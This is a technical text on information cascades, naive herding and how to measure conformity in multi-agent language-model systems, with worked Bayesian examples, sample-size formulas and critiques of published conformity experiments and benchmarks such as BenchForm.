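In Banerjee's example, 100 people choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone initially believes that A is very slightly more likely to be better. Each person also has a private tip, and all tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first. The second person sees that choice, works out that the first tip favoured A, and finds that it cancels their own. This leaves only the slight initial preference, so they choose A too. The second person would have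 chosen A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from that choice and faces the same decision, as does everyone after them. All 100 people end up at A, although their combined tips overwhelmingly favour B.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's simplest model has two options and no initial preference. We can put it in terms of the running example. A claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each agent runs its own independent check, which is right 70% of the time. The agents announce a verdict one after another. Each sees the earlier verdicts but not the checks behind them, and an agent whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin. Suppose the first two agents both say "true":

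1. Agent 1 has only its own check, so it announces the result. The others can infer that its check returned "true".
2. Agent 2 says "true" if its own check agrees. If its check returned "false", the two results cancel, its belief is 0.50, and it flips a coin.
3. Agent 3 sees two verdicts of "true". The first adds 0.847 to the log-odds. The second is weaker evidence because a coin may have decided it. Agent 2 would have said "true" with a probability of 0.85 if the claim is true and 0.65 if it is false, so its verdict adds log(0.85/0.65), or 0.268. The total of 1.116 is more than agent 3's own check can take away, so agent 3 says "true" whatever its check returns.
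4. Agent 4 knows that agent 3 would have said "true" either way and learns nothing from its verdict. It is in the same position as agent 3 and also says "true", as does every later agent.

This is an information cascade, which starts with agent 3. If the first two agents had disagreed, their checks would have cancelled out, and agent 3 would have been in the same position as agent 1.

A cascade can start on the wrong answer, and we can calculate how often. Let p be the probability that a check is right. Agent 1 is wrong with probability 1 − p. Agent 2 then joins it in the wrong answer if its own check is also wrong, or if its check is right but the coin falls the wrong way. So both are wrong with probability

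(1 − p)[(1 − p) + p/2] = (1 − p)(2 − p)/2

They disagree with probability p(1 − p), in which case the next two agents start again. In the long run a cascade is certain to start, and the probability that it is wrong is the first expression divided by the probability that a given pair agrees:

(1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

At p = 0.7 this comes to 0.39/1.58, or about 25%. It is about 37% at p = 0.6 and 6% at p = 0.9. A simple majority vote over nine checks that are each right 70% of the time would be wrong about 10% of the time, and more checks would lower that further. The cascade does worse because agents from the third onwards no longer reveal what their checks returned. The 25% figure assumes that agents flip a coin when their evidence is balanced. If they always follow their own check instead, the probability of a wrong cascade is about 16%.

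The evidence behind a cascade also stops growing once the cascade starts. A thousand verdicts of "true" support the same probability as the first two, 0.75, because the other 998 add no evidence.

Agent 3 also satisfies the original definition of conformity. When its own check returns "false", it never gives the verdict "true" if it cannot see the first two verdicts, and always does if it can. Seeing the majority therefore raises the probability of a matching verdict from 0 to 1, the largest possible effect. But its excess conformity is zero, because its justified posterior is 0.57 and a rational agent believes exactly that.

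### A herding theorem for agents that use language models

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Identifying Hate Speech Peddlers in Online Platforms*, proved a version of this result for agents that contain a language model. The model reads a text, such as a user's comment, and turns it into a few features. A separate component then applies Bayes' rule to those features and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss, for example whether to flag the user for spreading hate speech. Later agents see the action but not the text or its features. According to the theorem, with probability 1 the public belief stops changing after a finite number of agents, and every later agent takes the same action.

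The theorem has several assumptions:

- The fact that the agents are trying to work out never changes.
- The agents act one at a time and each sees all the earlier actions.
- The possible states and the features extracted from the text form finite sets.
- Every agent knows how likely each feature is in each state, and updates correctly.

The restriction to a finite set of features matters. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) showed that a wrong herd cannot last if private signals can be arbitrarily strong, because some agent eventually receives a signal strong enough to overturn it.

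The last assumption limits how far the theorem applies to ordinary multi-agent systems, because a separate component weighs other agents' choices by formula and the language model never does. The result shows that good Bayesian updating does not prevent herding, but it does not show that language models update this way when they read their peers' messages. In a longer paper, *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2025), Jain and Krishnamurthy report that the agents still herd if they share a finite number of private observations. They also argue that language models' individual choices are consistent with Bayesian decisions under limited attention, but this does not show that the models give each peer the weight it deserves.

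### Naive herding

Rational herding requires each agent to work out which earlier choices contain new evidence. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin's *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (2010) models people who don't do this. A naive herder assumes that each earlier person chose using only their own private information, although many of them were following others. As a result, the herder counts the earliest signals many times.

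The effect is easiest to see when agents report probabilities. Let s₁ be the log-odds from the first agent's check, s₂ from the second's, and so on. Agent 1 reports s₁ and agent 2 correctly reports s₁ + s₂. Agent 2's report already includes the first check, so a rational agent 3 would report s₁ + s₂ + s₃. A naive agent 3 adds both reports to its own evidence and gets 2s₁ + s₂ + s₃. A naive agent 4 does the same with all three earlier reports and gets 4s₁ + 2s₂ + s₃ + s₄. The weight on the first check doubles with each further agent and reaches 256 by agent 10.

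Suppose ten checks are each 70% accurate, and the first returns "true" while the other nine return "false". Together, the results justify a probability of about 0.001 for "true". In the naive sequence, agent 1 reports 0.70 and agent 2 reports 0.50. Agent 3 adds log-odds of 0.847 from the first report, zero from the second and −0.847 from its own check, so it also reports 0.50, as does every later agent. The group stays undecided despite nine checks against one, because the later agents overcount the first check enough to cancel all the others.

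Eyster and Rabin found that naive herders can become fully confident in a wrong answer, even when the choices they see are detailed enough that rational people would never herd on a wrong answer. On average, naive herders may do worse than if they had seen nobody else's choices. When choices are less detailed, rational people can also end up in wrong cascades, but they remain only moderately confident in them.

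A group of language models could easily herd in this way. In a discussion over several rounds, each agent's later messages reflect what it learned from the others, so an agent that treats every message as new evidence will become more confident each round. Visible popularity counts can also create such feedback in large groups. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of these counts on agents that recommended songs.

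We count naive herding as excess conformity, although it involves no wish to fit in. Measuring excess conformity therefore shows that an agent gave its peers too much weight, but not why.

### People often follow others too little

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the cascade model experimentally in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Students earned money for correctly guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each student privately drew a ball that pointed to the correct urn with a probability of 2/3, then announced a guess that the others heard. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses made one possible, and some cascades settled on the wrong urn.

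A larger body of data, however, shows that people follow others less than they should under Bayes' rule. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010), Georg Weizsäcker combined 13 experiments based on the model by Bikhchandani and colleagues and used the data to work out which choice would have paid best in each situation. When the best choice was to follow others against their own signal, participants earned only 53% of what they could have, barely more than by guessing. The average participant abandoned their own signal only when it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right, whereas a rational person would do so as soon as it was more likely to be wrong than right.

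These participants gave other people's choices too little weight, which is the opposite of excess conformity. But people don't always do this. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), whom Bara cites, showed experimentally that people double-count information from a common source. Someone can therefore underweight a stranger's single well-founded choice and still overweight ten reports from the same source. We should also test separately how much weight language models give to one independent peer and whether they notice when several peers are not independent of each other.

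### How herding differs from conformity

A rational herder and a conformist may both drop a correct answer and join a wrong majority. They differ mainly in whether the majority's reports deserved the weight the agent gave them. How a system works affects which explanation is plausible.

A cascade depends on agents seeing each other's choices but not the evidence behind them. If agents 1 and 2 had shown the results of their checks, agent 3 could have added them up correctly, and every later check would have counted. Agents in a debate usually explain their answers. If an agent reads its peers' full evidence, sees that it is weak, and still switches because most of them hold the same view, a cascade can't explain the switch. But agents often give reasons they produced after choosing an answer, or leave out what persuaded them, so some of the evidence remains hidden even in a long discussion.

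The cascade model also gives each agent one choice, in a fixed order. In a debate, agents first answer separately, which reveals each agent's private signal, at least roughly, before anyone can follow anyone else. This removes the usual starting point of a cascade. Agents can also come to agree without conforming. The economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that two rational people with the same prior who keep telling each other their posteriors eventually reach the same one. Agreement alone is therefore no evidence of bias, since we should expect it from good reasoners.

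Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasised that rational herds are also fragile. Public evidence stops growing once a cascade starts, so a single new piece of public information can break the cascade even after a thousand agents have agreed. By contrast, an agent that goes by the number of others who agree becomes harder to move as the majority grows.

### Tests that separate the two

These differences suggest experiments in which the majority stays the same and the experimenter changes what the agent knows about it. For agent 3, whose own check returned "false" after two verdicts of "true", the warranted belief is:

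| What the experimenter adds | Warranted probability of "true" | Warranted verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.57 | "True" |
| Agent 2's check returned "true" | 0.70 | "True" |
| Agent 2's check returned "false", and a coin decided its verdict | 0.30 | "False" |
| Agent 2 repeated agent 1's verdict without running a check | 0.50 | Either |
| A new public check, also 70% reliable, returns "false" | 0.36 | "False" |

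A rational herder follows these changes, while a conformist moves too little because the number of agents that said "true" is still two. The experimenter should include additions that raise the warranted belief as well as ones that lower it. Otherwise, an agent that becomes more sceptical after any additional note would look rational.

In the running example, the simplest such test is to tell the agent that its three peers copied one source. The warranted belief then falls from 0.59 to 0.39, a change of −0.81 in log-odds. If the agent's belief instead falls from 0.75 to 0.70, its log-odds fall by only 0.25, about 31% of the warranted adjustment. This measure separates the agent's response to dependence from its general tendency to be too confident.

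Shao and colleagues ran a test of this kind, although without social pressure. In each of 2,976 problems, a model saw six reports about a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt gave the reports' reliability, which ones shared a source and how strongly they depended on one another, so the researchers could calculate the exact posterior probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of it in all but one or two problems.

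Two smaller models did much worse. When three reports from one source agree, they should count as three if they are independent and as one if they are copies. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as about 3.9 and 2.9, respectively, so it adjusted for copying by about half as much as it should have. GPT-6 Luna often just repeated the prior probability from the prompt. Both smaller models ran with their reasoning turned off, while the two larger ones could reason before they answered, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the models themselves.

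The excellent results also depended on exact numbers. In a follow-up on 998 of the problems, Shao and colleagues replaced the numerical strength of the dependence with one of four verbal levels and left out some other figures. Opus 5.5 then matched the full-information posterior in only 319 cases, and Sol in 435. Some of this loss was unavoidable because the models had less information. But agents in real systems rarely get exact figures, so the results show that strong models can do the calculation when given the numbers, but not whether they will do it when they have to judge the dependence themselves. The models also had no earlier answer of their own to keep or change.

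*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) describes a test with less exact information. Language models had to decide whether to accept a claim in the news. They saw either one report or three copies of it from three different outlets, and in some runs a note told them that the copies came from one source. If a model believed the note and counted correctly, it should have treated the three copies like a single report:

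| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with a one-source note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| phi4 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

The figures are the shares of claims each model accepted. Llama 3.2 and phi4 hardly reacted to the note, as we would expect from a conformist or a naive herder. Gemini Pro overreacted, accepting fewer claims than it did with a single report and no note. The paper suggests that it treated the note as a warning. With the note, it also rejected true claims about invented people. A fall in agreement after such a note is therefore not enough to show that a model has accounted for the dependence. The experimenter also has to check whether the model's acceptance rate is close to its rate for a single report.

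An agent may also adjust too little for dependence among its peers because it handles dependent evidence of any kind badly. An experimenter can test this by replacing the peers with equally reliable and equally dependent measuring instruments, such as three displays connected to one sensor. If the agent overcounts the displays just as much, the problem is not specific to peers. If it overcounts only the peers, something about other agents' opinions contributes to the error.

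### How nine models weighed private and public evidence

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (Zhong et al., 2025) uses a design based on Anderson and Holt's to estimate how much weight models give to each kind of evidence. Zhong and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In each trial, a model received one private clue and the decisions of one to three human or AI advisers, then gave its own decision and a confidence level. The prompt stated how reliable the clue and each adviser were.

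There were three scenarios, each with its own reliability. In a legal case, every piece of evidence was right 55% of the time. The figure was 66.7% for a medical diagnosis and 70% for an investment decision. From the models' answers, Zhong and colleagues estimated a weight for each kind of evidence, where 1 means that the models used it exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. We can also convert each weight into the reliability that the models in effect assumed:

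| Scenario | Stated reliability | Weight of private clue | Weight of each adviser | Implied reliability of clue | Implied reliability of adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 54% | 58% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 60% | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 67% | 65% |

The models gave all the evidence too little weight in the medical and investment scenarios, but gave the advisers too much weight in the legal scenario. Zhong and colleagues conclude that high uncertainty makes models shift from weighing information to relying on the group in a "normative-like" way, much as people do when they follow others for approval.

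A simpler explanation is that the models handle weak probabilities badly. The weight of 1.55 at 55% reliability reflects a small absolute difference, since one adviser should add 0.20 to the log-odds and the models added 0.31. In effect, they treated advisers who were right 55% of the time as if they were right 58% of the time. Their average confidence in the better-supported legal verdict was 57%, 61% and 68% when it should have been 55%, 60% and 65%. The stated reliability of the advisers ranged from 55% to 70%, but the reliability implied by the models' answers ranged only from 58% to 65%. A model that distinguishes too little between stated reliabilities would produce this pattern for advisers without any social influence.

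The overweighting also had little effect on verdicts. One adviser against one equally reliable clue is a tie, so neither choice is wrong. Two advisers who contradict the clue are enough to warrant a switch. With the estimated weights, the models would therefore give the right verdict in every legal trial where the evidence favored one, though with slightly too much confidence.

The simpler explanation, that the models inflated every weak probability, does not fully explain the results, because they would then have overweighted the legal clue too, and its weight was only 0.81. When the clue and the advisers cancelled out, the models sided with the clue in 40% of legal trials, against 54% of medical and 61% of investment trials. These averages varied a lot, but they point in the same direction as the weights. In the legal scenario, then, the models favoured advisers over an equally reliable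 clue.

This preference need not be normative either. A model may treat experienced lawyers as more reliable than the stated 55%, or "lack of direct evidence" as less informative than the prompt claims. Relying on general knowledge instead of the stated figures is a mistake in this task, but it is still a way of judging evidence. The models also gave human and AI advisers almost identical weights in all three scenarios. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that this fits a statistical pattern learned from human text better than it fits a social identity, and they leave the cause open.

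Their design used each reliability in only one scenario, so the overweighting could come from the 55% figure or from something about the legal case. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to use all three reliabilities in all three scenarios. Replacing the advisers with additional clues of the same reliability would then show whether the models overweight weak evidence in general or only other agents' opinions.

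## Measuring conformity in a single agent

To measure majority influence, an experimenter needs one agent's answers to the same question with and without the majority. The full comparison takes five steps:

1. The agent answers the question without any information about its peers.
2. It answers again, still without its peers' answers. This is the no-majority control.
3. Starting from the same first answer, it answers after seeing the majority's answers and nothing else.
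4. Starting from the same first answer, it answers after seeing the majority's answers and reasons.
5. The experimenter compares the answers from steps 2, 3 and 4, question by question.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 are separate branches, each in its own conversation. If they shared one conversation, step 4 would also include what the agent had read and written in step 3, and the experimenter could not tell what effect the reasons had added.

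### Recording an independent first answer

Each agent should give its first answer in a separate call, with the same instructions, the same order of answer options and the same model settings.

An agent's first answer is weak evidence of how settled it is. Hao and colleagues set GPT-4o's temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words, to zero. Five copies with identical prompts still disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. When they made three identical calls for each of 198 graduate-level science questions, 22.4% of the pairs of answers to the same question differed.

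Lowering the temperature can also distort the measurement. An agent that would choose "true" 51% of the time will always choose it at temperature zero, so a drop to 49% can look like a complete reversal. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. It is better to repeat each call at the temperature used by the system under study.

Randomness causes a further problem when the experimenter keeps only the questions that the agent first got right. Suppose an agent knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses among four options on the other 40. It will get about 70 right, ten of them by luck. If it guesses afresh when asked again, it will get about 7.5 of those ten wrong. These changes, about 11% of its initially right answers, will look like conformity even if the majority had no influence. The same changes occur in the no-majority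 control, so comparing the two conditions can correct for them.

Some researchers assign the first answer instead. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) gave every agent the same initial preference and its peers the opposite one, then counted departures from that preference. This guarantees disagreement, but the agent may not believe the answer it supposedly gave. Hao and colleagues also assigned answers in one experiment, telling agents that they had previously chosen the correct option. That was true in only 253 of 500 cases. In 193 of the others, the agent had chosen the wrong answer that its peer was about to give, so an agent that switched to that answer may have been returning to its own view.

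### Asking again without the majority

The control should match the majority conditions in everything except the majority's messages. The reminder of the agent's first answer, the wording of the request and the output format should all be the same.

The amount of added text matters too. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested six small open-weight models on questions from seven datasets and measured how often they abandoned a right answer. The rate was 10.3% when the prompt only asked the model to double-check and 19.7% after six neutral reminders, such as one to review the question carefully. A control that is much shorter than the majority condition may therefore make the majority look more influential than it is.

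Hu and Qu also repeated an answer that was not among the options, such as "E" when the choices were A to D. The models abandoned correct answers in 15.2% of these cases, so text that merely looks like an answer had little effect.

The agent's private signal also has to stay the same. If the agent had a retrieved document or a test result when it first answered, it should have the same evidence in every later condition, along with its own earlier reasoning. Hao and colleagues reminded each agent of its earlier answer but not of the reasoning behind it, so in the condition with reasons, the agent could read its peers' arguments but not its own. This may have given the peers an advantage.

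### Showing the majority's answers and reasons

In step 3, the prompt adds only the peers' answers. The experimenter should fix the number of peers, their labels and the wording of their answers, and either fix or randomise their order. Hao and colleagues tested the effect of such choices on the science questions. The strict-conformity rate was 29.2% in the original design, 27.2% with the peers' answers shuffled and 25.6% with the prompt reworded. Both differences were small compared with the uncertainty in the original figure (95% interval: 24.2% to 34.4%).

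Their prompts did not mention a majority, a consensus or the peers' reliability. If a prompt calls the peers' answer "the consensus", the experiment also measures the effect of that word.

The agent should have the same opportunity to reason in every condition. In their baseline test, Soffer and colleagues told models to reply with only the letter of their answer. That makes runs easy to compare, but the result may not apply to a system whose agents reason before they answer.

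The experimenter also has to decide where the peers' answers come from. Using real peers shows how often an agent meets a wrong majority in practice, but real peers agree on most questions, which leaves few cases to study. Scripted peers can disagree with the agent on every question, but the resulting rate describes how the agent responds to a wrong majority, not how often the system will produce one. For the wrong answer, Hu and Qu normally used the wrong option that the model itself had found most plausible. A randomly chosen wrong option had slightly less effect.

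The difference between steps 2 and 3 measures the effect of seeing the answers, but that effect may not depend on the peers who gave them. To test this, Hu and Qu repeated the line "The answer is X" six times without naming a speaker. The models abandoned 66.5% of their right answers, compared with 57.4% when six numbered people gave the same wrong answer.

Majority influence still includes the whole change that the majority's answers cause, but an experimenter needs to test a version without speakers before attributing that change to social pressure. The models may have treated the unexplained lines as an answer key. They also had only 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

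Step 4 adds the peers' reasons, which contain arguments but also make the peers' answers longer and look more authoritative. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer more often when the answer came with generic text that didn't help solve the question. To test whether the arguments themselves persuade an agent, the experimenter should compare them with filler of the same length.

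### Eliciting probabilities

An experimenter can measure influence on verdicts just from whether the agent changes its answer, but needs the agent's probability for the majority's answer to calculate majority influence and excess conformity in log-odds.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. This can work when the prompt contains evidence with known reliability, but on ordinary questions, models may claim to be almost certain of all their answers. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o's average stated confidence was 99.5 out of 100 when it was right and 97.2 when it was wrong.

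Another way is to read the probabilities the model assigns to the next token, or piece of text. Just before the model answers, the experimenter takes the probabilities of the option letters and rescales them to add up to 1. Hu and Qu did this before and after showing the repeated answers. When a model abandoned a right answer, the wrong option had started with an average probability of only 0.06 and gained 0.79, so the models were not just switching between nearly equal options.

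This method suits models that answer immediately. A model that reasons first has usually settled on an answer before it writes the letter, so the letter's probability will be high even if the model was very unsure at the start. Hao and colleagues caution that their token probabilities do not measure uncertainty before reasoning.

For models that reason, the experimenter can run each prompt many times and use the share of runs that end in the majority's answer. This share is only a rough substitute for a belief, and it can be imprecise. Suppose the agent in the running example says "true" in 6 of 20 runs without the majority and in 15 of 20 runs with it. The shares are 0.30 and 0.75, so the estimated majority influence is again 1.95, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.3.

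Twenty runs are too few to establish excess conformity in this example. With independent 60% peers, the estimate is 0.73, and its interval includes zero. With 100 runs and the same shares, the interval would be about 0.28 to 1.18. The experimenter calculates the justified posterior, so only the runs with the majority add sampling error. Correcting for an agent that misreads its own evidence would also require the control runs, which would widen the interval to about 0.11 to 1.35. If the agent gives the same answer in every run, the log-odds are infinite. A common correction adds half a run to the count for each answer, so that 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 0.98.

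The experimenter has to use the same method in every condition and should take the private posterior from the no-majority control in step 2.

### BenchForm

Weng and colleagues introduced BenchForm, one of the first large benchmarks for conformity in language models, and used it to test models released between 2023 and 2024. Its 3,299 questions come from 13 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, an older collection of difficult problems. Some require logical deduction, and others require judgments about language, such as which of two sentences is sarcastic.

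Each model answers under five protocols. In four of them, six scripted peers with names such as Mary and John answer before the model does:

- **Raw:** the model answers alone.
- **Correct Guidance:** all six peers give the correct answer.
- **Wrong Guidance:** all six peers give the same wrong answer.
- **Trust:** the peers answer correctly in five earlier rounds, then give a wrong answer to the current question.
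- **Doubt:** the peers answer wrongly in five earlier rounds, then give the correct answer to the current question.

For Wrong Guidance, Trust and Doubt, the conformity rate is

conformity rate = (questions right in Raw and wrong under the protocol) / (questions right in Raw)

For Correct Guidance, the conformity rate is the share of questions the model gets wrong in Raw that it then gets right under Correct Guidance. The independence rate is the share of questions the model gets right in Raw that it also gets right in both Trust and Doubt.

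The results for five of the models were:

| Model | Conformity rate, Wrong Guidance | Conformity rate, Trust | Conformity rate, Doubt | Independence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% | 28.0% |

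These rates do not subtract the changes that would have occurred without peers. A model that guesses correctly on a true-or-false question has an even chance of getting it wrong the next time it is asked. This could have happened often on one set of BenchForm puzzles, which asked whether a statement was true, because GPT-4o got only 55% of them right in Raw. Weng and colleagues ran the GPT models at a temperature of 0.7 and repeated the whole experiment three times, so applying the conformity formula to two of the Raw runs would have provided a baseline.

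The rate also counts every wrong answer, even if it differs from the one the peers gave. On questions with more than two options, a model could therefore raise its conformity rate without agreeing with its peers.

The Doubt protocol has a more basic problem. The peers' final answer is correct, so a model that answers incorrectly has rejected the current majority's answer, even though it gave that correct answer itself in Raw. The peers' five earlier mistakes are a good reason to pay less attention to them, but not to abandon a right answer because they now agree with it. Alternatively, the model might have imitated the wrong answers from the earlier rounds. In either case, the earlier discussion influenced the model, but calling this conformity to the majority is misleading.

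Weng and colleagues found that Doubt caused the most errors. Its average error rate across the largest model in each of five series was 47.2%, compared with 31.3% for Trust and 23.5% for Wrong Guidance. They concluded that models form doubt more readily than trust. That may be right, but the peers in Doubt give correct answers, so the 47.2% does not measure how often models gave up an answer to follow a wrong majority. The independence rate combines resistance to wrong peers in Trust with acceptance of right peers in Doubt, so a low value could come from low resistance, low acceptance or random changes.

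A model can have a low conformity rate even when its peers influence it strongly. This was apparently the case for Llama 3.1 70B, which had a conformity rate of 9.2% in Wrong Guidance, because the peers often pushed it away from their answer. It got 64.1% of all questions right alone, 45.4% when all six peers were right and 73.7% when all six were wrong.

Weng and colleagues describe BenchForm as a "necessary, yet not sufficient" test for conformity. Its comparison of peers who are right with peers who are wrong remains useful, but it needs a control that makes the same request without a majority and, ideally, a count of how often the model adopts the peers' exact answer.

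### Three figures from one experiment

The experiment by Hao and colleagues with five copies of GPT-4o included such a control. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions. Missing data removed eight of these, and the remaining 1,040, with five agents each, gave 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent answered again under three conditions: alone, after seeing its four peers' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasons.

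Agents changed 36.98% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 46.85% when they saw their peers' answers, and 50.56% when they saw reasons as well. These rates apply only to questions on which the group had already disagreed, where we should expect agents to be less settled in their answers. On the science questions, for example, agents that reconsidered alone changed 39.2% of their answers where the group had disagreed, but only 16.7% in a separate test that covered all the questions.

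The totals for the two conditions without reasons conceal changes in both directions:

| | Kept first answer after seeing peers' answers | Changed after seeing peers' answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept first answer alone | 2,183 | 1,094 | 3,277 |
| Changed alone | 581 | 1,342 | 1,923 |
| Total | 2,764 | 2,436 | 5,200 |

We can draw three different figures from this table, and each answers a different question.

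Agents changed their answers after seeing their peers' in 2,436 of 5,200 cases, or 46.9%. This rate is useful for predicting how much answers will move during a discussion, but it includes changes that would have happened anyway, as well as 295 changes to answers that no peer had given.

Showing the agent its peers' answers raised the probability that it changed its own answer by an average of 9.9 percentage points. In 1,094 of the 5,200 cases, the agent changed its answer only when it saw its peers' answers, and in 581 it changed only when it didn't see them, a net increase of 513 cases.

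The strict-conformity rate measures how often an agent that kept its answer when alone adopts a peer's answer. This happened in 960 of the 3,277 pairs that kept their answer when alone, or 29.3%. The rate is higher than 9.9% partly because it excludes agents that changed their answer when alone and does not subtract the 581 cases in the opposite direction. The 960 cases are 18.5% of all 5,200 pairs.

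The strict-conformity rate still includes random changes, because the agent gave only one control answer. Suppose an agent repeats its first answer 70% of the time, whatever its peers say. Over 100 questions, it will keep about 70 answers in the control. When it answers again after seeing its peers' answers, it will change about 21 of those 70. If each new answer happens to match a peer's, the agent's strict-conformity rate is 30%, although its peers had no influence.

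The 581 cases suggest that such randomness was substantial. Among agents that kept their answer after seeing their peers' answers, 21% changed it when they reconsidered alone. Some of these agents may have kept their answer because a peer agreed with them, so we can't subtract the 21% from the 29.3% to find the true effect.

A second control run would give a better baseline. The experimenter could take the agents that kept their answer in the first control and count how many moved to a peer's answer in the second, even though they had not seen it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly compares two samples from the same model to measure how large a difference arises when there is no real effect. With many runs per condition, the experimenter can compare the probability of each answer directly.

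The measures can differ widely, as they do for another model, Qwen3-Plus. It changed 74.1% of its answers when alone but only 47.8% after seeing its peers' answers, so seeing them lowered the rate of change by 26 points. Yet of the roughly 437 answers it kept when alone, it abandoned 169 for a peer's answer, a strict-conformity rate of about 39%, which is higher than GPT-4o's. That rate is hard to interpret, because a model that changes three quarters of its answers when alone may keep the rest largely by chance.

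### A peer's answer and the majority's answer

None of these figures isolates the majority's influence, because Hao and colleagues counted a switch to any peer's answer as conformity. If three of an agent's four peers agreed with it, the agent could conform in this sense only by switching to the fourth peer's answer.

We can estimate how often this happened from their detailed results. Of the 960 switches, 644 changed whether the agent was right. In about 99 of these, the agent switched from an answer that three of its four peers shared to the one the fourth had given. In about 167 others, two peers shared the agent's original answer, so at most two could have given the new one. So at least 41% of the 644 switches were to an answer that at most half of the peers had given.

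The agents still responded to how many peers agreed with them. Among agents that were initially right and had kept their answer when alone, 68.4% switched to a peer's wrong answer when no peer agreed with them, but only 6.3% switched when three peers agreed with them. An experiment on majority influence should therefore record how many peers gave each answer and analyse switches to the majority answer separately from switches to a minority answer.

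### Harmful and beneficial switches

Of the 960 switches, 295 were harmful and 349 were beneficial. These counts are not directly comparable because agents had different opportunities to make each kind of switch.

Of the agents that kept their answer when alone, 1,466 were initially right and 1,811 were initially wrong. Of those that were wrong, 891 had no peer with the right answer, so they could not have corrected themselves by adopting a peer's answer. Among the other 920, 38% switched to the right answer, while 20% of the agents that were initially right switched to a wrong one.

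Part of this gap arose because the agents that were initially right tended to have more peers who agreed with them. After Hao and colleagues adjusted for this difference, the beneficial rate was still 8.75 points higher (95% interval about 4.3 to 13.4). GPT-4o therefore adopted right answers somewhat more readily than wrong ones, even without reading its peers' reasons. It may have recognised some of the right answers once it saw them.

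Compared with reconsidering alone, seeing peers' answers made individual agents more accurate on the divided questions but did not improve the group's majority vote. On those questions, individual accuracy rose from 36.9% at the start to 42.2% when agents reconsidered alone, 44.5% when they saw their peers' answers and 45.9% when they also saw reasons. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 76.22% of the time at first, 77.35% after agents reconsidered alone, 77.18% after they saw peers' answers and 77.35% after they saw both answers and reasons.

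The two figures are identical because full discussion, compared with reconsidering alone, corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. Discussion also used 57% more tokens. Individual answers improved, but not enough to improve the vote. The experiment covered one round of discussion among copies of one model, so different models or longer discussions could give another result.

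### How many questions an experiment needs

An experiment that is too small can easily miss a real effect. Suppose 10% of answers change in the control and 20% change when the agent sees the majority. With a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, the number of independent items needed in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

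where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. With 0.10 and 0.20, this gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 196, so about 200 items per condition. Smaller effects need far more. Distinguishing 10% from 15% takes nearly 700 items per condition.

The formula assumes that each condition uses unrelated questions. Testing both conditions on the same questions usually requires fewer of them, because each answer has its own control. Miller recommends this paired analysis for comparing models, and the same reasoning applies here. At the rates Hao and colleagues found, separate sets would require about 390 independent questions per condition, while a shared set would require about 250. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, can calculate sample sizes with a similar formula and run simulations when questions are not independent across conditions.

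Repeated answers to one question do not count as independent answers. Ten answers to each of 20 questions make 200 answers, but they may all reflect what is unusual about those 20 questions. The previous section's approximation for correlated peers also applies here. If k answers to one question have a correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to about k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent answers. With five agents answering each question and a correlation of 0.3, each question yields the equivalent of about 2.3 independent answers. The experimenter would then need 88 questions, or 440 agent-question pairs, to get the equivalent of 200 independent answers.

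The uncertainty intervals must also account for this. One method is to draw whole questions at random with replacement, along with all their answers, recalculate the result and repeat thousands of times. Hao and colleagues did so 20,000 times and obtained an interval of 27.5% to 31.2% for their strict-conformity rate. Treating all the pairs as independent would have given a slightly narrower interval, about 27.7% to 30.9%. But on one reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

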